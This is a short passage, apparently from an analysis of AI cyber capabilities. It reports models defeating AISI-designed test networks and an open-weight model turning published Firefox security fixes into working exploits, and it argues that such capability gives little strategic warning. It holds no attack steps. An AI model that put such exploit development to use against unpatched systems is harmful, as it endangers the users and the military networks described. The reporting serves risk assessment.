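The pace of improvement is harder to dismiss than any single result. Between April and December, models went from beating a weakly defended network to beating one that AISI had designed to be much harder. Weaker models are also catching up. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. A military network that takes months to install updates could be exposed for much longer if the attacker knew what software it used.

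A hacking capability also gives less warning than a fleet of interceptors. The victim would have no construction to photograph and might not recognize the threat until the attack. In that case, only the safeguards already in place would help.
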